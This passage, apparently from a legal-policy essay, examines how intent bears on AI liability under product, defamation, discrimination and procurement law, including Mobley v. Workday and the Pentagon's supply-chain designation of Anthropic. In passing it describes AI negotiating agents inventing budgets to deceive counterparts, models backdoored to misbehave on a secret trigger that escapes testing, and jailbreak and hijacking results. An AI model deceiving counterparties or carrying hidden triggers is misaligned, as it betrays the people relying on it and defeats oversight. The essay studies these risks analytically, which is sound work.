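The defendant's state of mind also affects the size of a punitive award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court called the reprehensibility of the conduct the most important factor, and said this depends partly on whether the harm came from deliberate malice or mere accident. It added that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the retailer's customers received $100,000 in compensation, a punitive award of $1 million or more would be hard to defend.

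Criminal law depends most on intent. Prosecutors could charge the engineer with computer crimes or espionage, but would have little to charge an honest developer with. The *Model Penal Code* offense of recklessly endangering another person requires a danger of death or serious injury, which a list of furniture orders rarely creates. Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures could write new endangerment offenses for people who knowingly deploy badly controlled AI in high-risk settings. They would keep criminal law as a backstop, and they warn that broad versions of these offenses would discourage useful work.

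The missing login may even help the stranger who copied the data. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and a friend collected about 114,000 email addresses from the phone company AT&T by trying one ID number after another on an unprotected web address. A jury convicted Auernheimer, but in 2014 an appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The court also noted that nobody had shown he broke through a password or other barrier.

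### Europe's liability without fault

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet, whereas American law leaves this in doubt. The directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts can consider cybersecurity and the effects of a system's ability to keep learning.

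People harmed by an unsafe product can claim compensation whether sabotage, bias or accident made it unsafe. An outsider exploiting the defect doesn't reduce the maker's liability. If a coding assistant leaves a smart lock's control page open and a burglar uses it to damage someone's home, the lock's maker can't deduct the burglar's share from what it owes.

Proof is often the main obstacle in AI cases, and the directive makes it easier for claimants. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may rebut either presumption.

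One defense does depend on knowledge. A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time, although countries may restrict this defense. The test is what anyone could have known, so a developer who skips a standard security test can't use the defense for a defect the test would have revealed.

However, the retailer's customers would struggle to use the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. Privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial losses don't trigger liability by themselves, and businesses can't claim. The directive's introductory text distinguishes software from "mere source code", which isn't a product, so lawyers may argue about whether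 the defect lies in the assistant or only in the text it wrote.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. It is debatable whether this exemption covers DeepSeek-R1, because the company that gives it away also sells access to its models. But a business that builds a free model into a product it sells is liable for defects in the whole product, including those in the model.

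For the leak itself, customers in the EU would rely on data protection law, which treats intent differently for compensation and fines. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the retailer must compensate people for damage from a violation unless it proves it was not responsible. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that the seriousness of the company's fault does not affect the amount of compensation. When a regulator sets a fine for the same violation, it must consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently.

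The product directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by December 9, 2026. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. EU directives don't directly impose duties on private companies, so an injured person can't sue a developer under the directive alone and needs to check the law of the country where they sue. If that country is late in adopting its law, its courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Products that were already on the market remain under the old rules unless a later update changes them so substantially that they count as new.

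### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

Ayres and Balkin propose two rules for laws that require a mental state. One is the presumption that a program intends the foreseeable results of what it does. Under the other, where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Negligence and strict liability would apply as they do now.

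Both rules rest on the principle that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a person with a program. If the retailer would be liable for a page written by a human programmer, it should be liable for the same page written by an AI assistant. A company that uses AI to manage clients' money should owe them the same high duty as a human trustee. Ayres and Balkin would also divide responsibility along the supply chain, with duties matched to the roles of the company that pretrains a model, the one that fine-tunes it and the one that offers it to the public.

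A person who infringes copyright without meaning to is still liable, but in the United States a willful infringer may owe more, up to $150,000 per work. Since a program can't act willfully, Ayres and Balkin would look at the company's precautions. They propose letting an AI company claim fair use, a defense to infringement, only if it has taken reasonable steps such as filters that stop a model from reproducing long passages. A 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance similarly proposed strict liability for violations of securities law unless the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

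The presumption about foreseeable results is the weaker of the two rules. Ayres and Balkin compare it with intentional torts, where they say the law already presumes that people intend the consequences of their actions. But the legal commentary they cite is about people who know that a result is certain or substantially certain. Nearly all mistakes by today's coding assistants are foreseeable but not certain, so the presumption could treat even a slip as an intentional wrong.

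### Defamation by a program

To win a defamation case, American public figures must prove a mental state called "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to look for this in a language model. They would treat the model as a badly designed product and ask whether its developer took reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering, testing and warning users.

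They would still judge human users by their own intentions. Someone who prompts an AI system for damaging claims about a politician, without caring whether they are true, and publishes the result would be acting with actual malice.

Their essay mentions a then-pending lawsuit against OpenAI by Mark Walters, an American radio host. When a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint, it falsely said the complaint accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had seen warnings about errors and didn't believe the claim, Walters had suffered no financial loss, and he could not prove actual malice.

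Ayres and Balkin's rule would have removed only the last of these obstacles, and Walters would still have lost. The court also found no negligence, because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. In its view, holding a company liable merely for releasing a system that it knows can make mistakes would amount to strict liability. A standard of reasonable care helps a claimant only if someone can show what a more careful developer would have done.

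Two later lawsuits against Google have facts more favorable to the plaintiffs. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued in 2025, alleging that an AI-written search summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. It says it lost customers as a result. If the courts treat the company as a private party, it would generally need to prove only negligence, so Ayres and Balkin's rule would change little.

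Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025, alleging that its AI had falsely accused him of crimes. He says he had complained to the company repeatedly. If proved, those complaints would be evidence of what people at Google knew, so a court could look for actual malice in the usual way. Intent is much easier to prove after somebody has reported a false statement than when the AI first makes it.

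A serious objection to Ayres and Balkin's rule is that it makes people's free speech protection depend on the tools they use. Suppose a newspaper publishes a false sentence about a senator. If a reporter wrote it, the senator must prove actual malice, but if the reporter used a language model, proof that the newspaper was careless might be enough. Liability can frighten the editor and the developer into silence, so Ayres and Balkin's point that it can't frighten a program doesn't answer the objection. A developer that feared lawsuits might make its model refuse to discuss any politician's misconduct, including real misconduct.

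The objection is weaker for code than for speech about politics. Nobody's contribution to public debate depends on leaving customer records unprotected.

### Gervais and Nay's factors

Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another, without giving the system any rights or duties of its own. They propose five factors:

| Factor | Favors treating the conduct as intentional | The missing login |
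| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | The system chose its own methods under a broad instruction | Moderate, because the assistant decided how to build the page |
| Persistence | It adapted to obstacles and kept pursuing a goal | Absent in a slip |
| Reliance | Its design leads people to trust it | Strong, if it presents its code as finished and safe |
| Opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why it acted as it did | Strong |
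| Setting | It works in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people | Moderate for a shop, strong for a clinic |

The approach works best when a system deceives someone. In another of their experiments, Gervais and Nay had AI agents negotiate contracts with each other 100 times. Nobody had told the agents to bluff, but they invented budget limits and costs. Suppose the retailer's agent does this to a supplier, who lowers its price as a result. Fraud usually requires a person who knows that a statement is false, and nobody at the retailer knew about the invented budget. Autonomy, persistence and reliance all support treating the lie as the retailer's own. Otherwise the retailer would keep the lower price, even though it would have been liable if an employee had told the same lie.

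In the case of the missing login, the factors conflict. Gervais and Nay don't say how to weigh them, so two judges could reach opposite results on the same facts. Gervais and Nay see it as an advantage that a system's conduct may count as intentional in tort law but not in criminal law. That flexibility is reasonable, but a developer also needs to know what a given field will require before releasing a product.

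A deeper problem is that opacity has nothing to do with aiming at a result. A random error in a system that nobody understands scores high on opacity, while a deliberately planted flaw scores low if its author kept careful notes. Gervais and Nay are right to care about opacity, because companies shouldn't benefit from being unable to explain their own products. But courts can deal with that through rules of evidence. Gervais and Nay themselves suggest that courts could assume the worst about a company that controls a system and can't reconstruct what it did. This would give companies a reason to keep logs without requiring courts to call accidents intentional.

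Their comparison with animals also suggests that courts may not need to find intent very often. The keeper of a tiger, or of a dog known to be dangerous, pays for the harm it does, whatever the animal wanted. Gervais and Nay point out that AI differs from animals because people design it. That is a reason to hold its designers responsible, but not necessarily to describe the system's behavior as intentional. They also propose compulsory insurance or shared compensation funds for harm that is foreseeable but hard to trace to a particular mistake, neither of which requires a finding of intent.

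### Discrimination with and without intent

The question of intent is sharper in discrimination claims, because American law has separate rules for intentional and unintentional discrimination. Suppose the retailer uses an AI system to screen job applicants. The system learned from earlier hiring decisions and gives lower scores to women, though nobody intended it to.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. It usually requires proof of intent. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognized it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high school diploma or test scores for jobs that didn't need them, which excluded many Black workers. In 1991, Congress wrote the rule into Title VII, the main federal law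 on job discrimination.

A disparate impact case under Title VII has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and a business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an effective alternative with less discriminatory results.

Under federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four fifths (80%) of the most successful group's rate is generally evidence of a disparity. If the retailer's system passes 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below that threshold. The retailer would then have to justify the system.

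Intent also affects the remedies available under Title VII. Victims of intentional discrimination can receive compensatory and punitive damages, up to a combined limit of $50,000 to $300,000 per victim, depending on the employer's size. In disparate impact cases, courts can order the employer to pay lost wages and change the practice, but they can't award compensatory or punitive damages.

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, aims to end the use of disparate impact as far as possible. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop relying on the theory when enforcing civil rights laws. Applicants can still bring their own lawsuits, because an executive order can't repeal an act of Congress. But they have lost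 the help of an agency that can investigate employers, which matters when the evidence is inside a company's software.

### Texas and Colorado

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A disparate impact alone is not sufficient to prove that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Penalties for violations that can't be corrected range from $80,000 to $200,000 each.

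Colorado first took the opposite approach. Its 2024 act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, whether or not anyone intended it, which is close to the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin recommend. The legislature postponed the act to June 30, 2026, and it never took effect. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that no longer contains the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper explains in *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Negligence claims therefore can't rely on the 2024 act's duty of care, which Gervais and Nay still cite as a basis for them.

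The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, in fields such as hiring, housing, lending and health care. A legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It has no intent test of its own and leaves the definition of discrimination to existing law. Its new duties mostly concern information:

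- Developers must tell the businesses that use their systems about intended uses, known risks and the kinds of training data.
- Businesses must tell people when such a system will help decide about them, and explain its role within 30 days of an unfavorable decision.
- People can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

Under existing discrimination law, the court divides responsibility between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other, and a company can't defend itself by pointing out that software made the decision. As in Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and companies usually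 get 60 days to correct a violation, though a company can lose that chance if it violates the duties knowingly or repeatedly.

The two states differ less than it first appears. A rejected applicant in Dallas can still sue an employer for disparate impact under Title VII, which applies in both states, or under Texas's own employment law. The Texas act adds a penalty that will rarely apply, since few companies will leave evidence that they wanted their software to discriminate. Colorado's law creates no new right to sue, but the explanations it requires could help rejected applicants discover that they have a claim.

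### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, may decide how far a software vendor is responsible for disparities it may not have intended. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that its screening tools rejected him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. His disparate impact claim was enough for the case to continue. Judge Lin warned that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws", according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

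In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Judge Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed in March 2026, as Mealey's reported in *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt*. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

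More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the applicants also want to represent nationwide classes on race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to reject those classes and break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each employer switches on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. Judge Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has found that the software discriminated against anyone.

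The filings also show that applicants still have much to prove even when they don't need to prove intent. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyze age, because the data Workday had to hand over doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Workday adds that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. If that comparison is representative, it seriously weakens the claim that the AI caused the rejections. But it relies on applicants' own accounts, and rejection rates could differ even where those accounts are similar.

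Workday has tested its software for bias, but the applicants can't see the data. A magistrate judge ruled it confidential in May 2026 because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results in their legal work (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The ruling may encourage companies to test, since they can do so without creating evidence against themselves. But it also makes it harder for applicants to learn what a vendor knew, which they would have to prove if the law required intent.

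### Requiring intent when no person decides

The best argument for requiring intent is that liability for disparities can push companies into a different kind of discrimination. Groups of applicants may differ in experience or qualifications for reasons that neither the vendor nor the employer caused. A vendor that fears lawsuits over the resulting disparities could remove them by adjusting scores according to race or sex. But Title VII forbids employers to do that with employment tests, and a person who loses a job because of such an adjustment has suffered disparate treatment. Executive Order 14281 rests on a similar argument. The problem is worse for a vendor like Workday, which can't know the needs of every employer among the more than 11,500 organizations that it says use its software.

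On the other side, an intent requirement would shield employers that automate their decisions. A recruiter who marks down older applicants out of prejudice is breaking the law. If a system learns the same pattern from that recruiter's past decisions and applies it to a million applicants, it would harm far more people, but there may be no one who intended to discriminate and so no one to hold liable. Employers would also benefit from not checking what their systems do, like the developer that never runs a test.

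Courts could look for intent in the system's behavior. If investigators submit the same résumé twice, changing only the graduation year, and the score drops for the older applicant, the system is responding to age or something close to it. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an employer's policy of excluding women from certain jobs was disparate treatment even though its purpose was protective. So a rule based openly on a protected trait can be disparate treatment without a hostile motive. But the managers at Johnson Controls knew about their policy. It is unclear whether an employer "treats" applicants differently through a rule that nobody there wrote or knew about.

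Proof that a vendor knew of the harm may not be enough either. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans that mostly benefited men, the Supreme Court required proof that lawmakers had acted because of the harm to women, not merely in spite of it. If Texas courts read the state's new act the same way, a vendor that learns from its own tests that its software rejects older applicants, and sells it anyway, would not violate the act.

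The worry about quotas is easier to answer for AI than for human recruiters. A developer can often reduce a disparity by removing information irrelevant to the job and retraining the system, without giving anyone extra points for race or sex. It can also test several versions on the same applications before choosing one, so evidence about less discriminatory alternatives should be easier to obtain than it was for Duke Power's diploma rule. Disparate impact law also allows an employer to keep a practice that the job requires, even if it produces a disparity.

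For these reasons, it makes sense to require intent for punitive damages but not for an order to fix the system or pay lost wages. Title VII already divides the remedies roughly this way. But applicants can use the rule only if someone has recorded what the software did. A law requiring employers to keep each applicant's score, the version of the system that produced it, and separately stored data on age, race and sex would probably have helped both sides in *Mobley* more than another definition of intent.

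## Government procurement: excluding a product or excluding a supplier

A court usually examines a supplier's intent after somebody has suffered harm. A government buyer may have to consider it before signing a contract.

Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy the retailer's coding assistant, but finds in testing that it produces pages without logins. If the assistant learned this from tutorials, excluding the product is enough, because the agency can reject the current version, wait for a repair and test again. If the developer's owners ordered the flaw, the same people would supply the repair, and they would have learned from the rejection what the agency can detect, so the agency has good reason to exclude the supplier.

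Testing can also miss a planted flaw. If the assistant leaves out the check on only one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random requests has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. So a buyer may reasonably ask who built the model and what they want.

The opposing view is that agencies should test how a product performs and ignore the cause of any failure. A leak of personal records harms people just as much when the supplier meant well. Performance tests also catch the mistakes of honest suppliers, and they set a standard that a supplier can meet, whereas a supplier can hardly prove that it has no bad intentions. Officials could also use suspicion as a pretext for punishing a company they dislike.

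### Two definitions of supply-chain risk

Two US statutes let agencies exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010, and the second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, in 2018 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | Heads of executive agencies |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
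| The conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| The result | Surveillance of a system, or denial, disruption or other degradation of its function | Surveillance, denial, disruption or other manipulation of a product's function or data |
| Where a supplier can challenge it | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

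Neither definition fits a behavior that a model learned from tutorials, because nobody subverted or manipulated anything. Under ordinary procurement rules, an agency can still refuse to buy the model.

Agencies had rarely used these powers. Lawfare, a legal publication, identified only one publicly reported case before 2026, in September 2025. Then the Pentagon used both statutes against Anthropic, an American company it had been praising as a supplier.

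### The dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract; Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model. The Pentagon nevertheless gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

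That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth made the formal determination under both statutes on March 3.

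Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that suspended the president's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under section 3252. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

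### Can an open disagreement make a supplier an adversary?

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, not openly taking a position on contract terms. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". In her view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it asks probing questions or "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

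The government's main evidence was a four-page memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its contractors test every replacement before approving it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and relied on its distrust of the company.

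Judge Lin found no good reason to expect sabotage because of that distrust. Michael had objected to Anthropic's statements in the press and to an Anthropic executive's questioning of the use of Claude in a military operation. But the government identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use.

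Judge Lin also examined the government's intent, because the Constitution forbids officials from punishing a company for its speech. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, which makes little sense if he feared the company would sabotage it. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic.

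The designation also failed on procedure. Section 3252 requires the Pentagon to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and to tell Congress which ones it considered. Hegseth had stated that there were none, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. The government also conceded that no statute supported his order against all commercial dealings with Anthropic, which would have applied even to companies whose business with Anthropic was unrelated to the military.

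The scope of the section 3252 designation fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Judge Lin that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general license, to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could prohibit that separately. But if Anthropic might secretly poison its models, code written by Claude would be an obvious place to hide a flaw.

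### The government's case without malice

The government can make a better argument that doesn't depend on Anthropic being malicious. A commander who plans an operation around software needs to know it will work, and a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed, whatever the motive behind it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. His employer, the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the government.

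According to Lawfare, the government also worried that Anthropic might use undisclosed guardrails to build its own moral views into Claude, endangering soldiers and civilians. This is technically possible, since Tan and colleagues showed that a model can be trained to misbehave only when a secret marker appears, and the Pentagon's tests might never include that marker. A signed contract would not remove the danger either. On this view, Anthropic's sincerity makes it a less reliable military supplier, because a company with strong convictions has a reason to act on them.

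The D.C. Circuit accepted much of this argument on September 25, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion. Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that section 4713 "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a long inquiry into every use of Claude by every major contractor.

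CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains how the majority reached this reading. They took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. A supplier that controls how its product works and declines to allow some uses therefore meets the definition. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns that this reading could cover ordinary license terms.

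Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covers only subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears in the statute alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously". At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation a "spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. She also pointed out that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

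The two rulings do not formally conflict. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. The designation under section 3252 is void, but the one under section 4713 still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

Both disputes may continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal Judge Lin's decision. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,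 thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The majority is right that a supplier's restrictions can harm a buyer even if the supplier means well. But a buyer can plan around a restriction it knows about, by using another model for the prohibited tasks or declining to buy. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A hidden restriction is more dangerous because the buyer discovers it only when the product fails.

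Open refusal is also weak evidence of future sabotage. A company that planned to restrict Claude secretly could have accepted the Pentagon's terms, kept the contract and trained the restriction into the next version. Anthropic instead stated its limits and risked losing the business. Its refusal doesn't guarantee future honesty, but it gives the Pentagon no more reason to expect hidden guardrails from Anthropic than from a supplier that signed.

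Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the same label covers a company that secretly plants flaws and one that openly enforces its contract. Another agency can't tell from the label whether to search its systems for hidden code or read the license more carefully.

### Intentional bias in Executive Order 14319

President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires accurate and objective answers to factual questions and does not mention the developer's intent. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", developers shall not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

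The White House budget office issued guidance on December 11, 2025, in memorandum M-26-04. Agencies must put both principles into their contracts for language models. They must also obtain basic documentation, including the acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that needs to know more can ask about training, bias tests and the controls built around the model. Under the order, the budget office is to avoid requiring disclosure of model weights where practicable.

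An agency would struggle to tell from this information whether a developer had encoded a slant intentionally. Suppose the Labor Department uses a model to summarize public comments on a proposed minimum wage, and the summaries give more space to supporters. The developer might have told the people who rated the model's answers during training to favor higher wages. The raters might have preferred such answers on their own. Or the slant might come from the newspapers and websites used in pretraining.

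The agency could start by swapping the positions in a set of comments while keeping their length and quality the same. If supporters of the wage increase still get more space, the model has a slant, but the agency can't tell from this test where the slant came from.

The developer could run the same comments through a copy saved before post-training. A slant that appears only in the finished model probably came from data or scores that people chose, but they may not have intended the slant. A developer could select dry answers about economics, like those in Graham and colleagues' study, for their accuracy without thinking about the political effect.

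Written instructions would be the best evidence of intent. If the rating guide says to present higher wages favorably, the agency doesn't need to guess. But a rule that depends on such documents rewards companies that write little down. A developer that publishes detailed principles for its model is easier to accuse than a competitor with an equally slanted model and no written policy, because critics can quote the principles.

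To correct an accidental slant in the summaries, the developer has to decide what a balanced summary looks like and train the model to produce it, which is an intentional judgment about a political subject. Under a strict reading, the order could therefore be harder on a developer that corrects a bias than on one that leaves it alone.

Under the exception for disclosed judgments, a developer can publish its standard for balance, so that an agency can check the model against it and decide whether the standard is acceptable. The order also requires contracts to make the supplier pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the supplier broke these terms and did not correct the problem within a reasonable time. During that period, the agency can report the slanted summaries, wait for a new version and repeat the test without having to determine what the developer originally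 intended.

### DeepSeek: who owns it and how it performs

Governments have mostly restricted DeepSeek because of where the company is based and who could control it. Texas banned its app from state government devices in January 2025, and Taiwan barred government agencies from using its services around the same time. Australia followed in February, citing advice about security threats. The Czech government banned it from the state administration in July, after its cybersecurity agency warned about the Chinese state's legal power over the company. All these decisions came before CrowdStrike published its findings about insecure code.

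The US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 goes further. It requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its backer, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, from its systems, even if the model has passed every security test. The ban also covers AI companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, though the Pentagon can grant waivers for purposes such as research and testing.

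In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data because it considered the company's answers about how it handled that data wholly inadequate. DeepSeek could meet that objection by changing its conduct, while remaining a Chinese company.

On September 30, 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many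 inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

An agency could reasonably refuse to give R1-0528 access to its email because of the hijacking result alone. But the result is poor evidence of hostility, because weak defenses also endanger DeepSeek's Chinese customers. CAISI's evaluation included no models from other Chinese developers, so it can't show whether the weakness has anything to do with China. The figures also apply only to the versions CAISI tested, and a later DeepSeek model might do much better or worse.

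China's rule about "core socialist values" gave DeepSeek a publicly known reason to shape its political narratives deliberately, so the company would have trouble calling their slant an accident under the standard in Executive Order 14319. The insecure code could still be unintended.

### Ownership as a substitute for intent

A buyer can learn from a supplier's ownership who has power over it. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work, so even a Chinese company that wants to be honest with foreign customers may be unable to refuse an order from the state. The state's intent is what matters, and it could change after the buyer signs the contract, so a spotless record at DeepSeek would be only limited reassurance.

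Ownership is also easier to establish than intent. An agency can usually check who owns a supplier before buying from it, and a company knows in advance whether an ownership rule applies to it. Officials applying such a rule don't have to judge the tone of a chief executive's remarks to the press.

But it will exclude many harmless suppliers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 20 companies under a hostile government's control would plant a flaw in its products, compared with one in 500 elsewhere. An agency that excludes the whole first group turns away 19 honest companies for every dishonest one. That may be reasonable for a missile system but not for a library catalog. The agency would still face some risk from the second group, which includes the American developer whose engineer secretly works for a foreign intelligence service.

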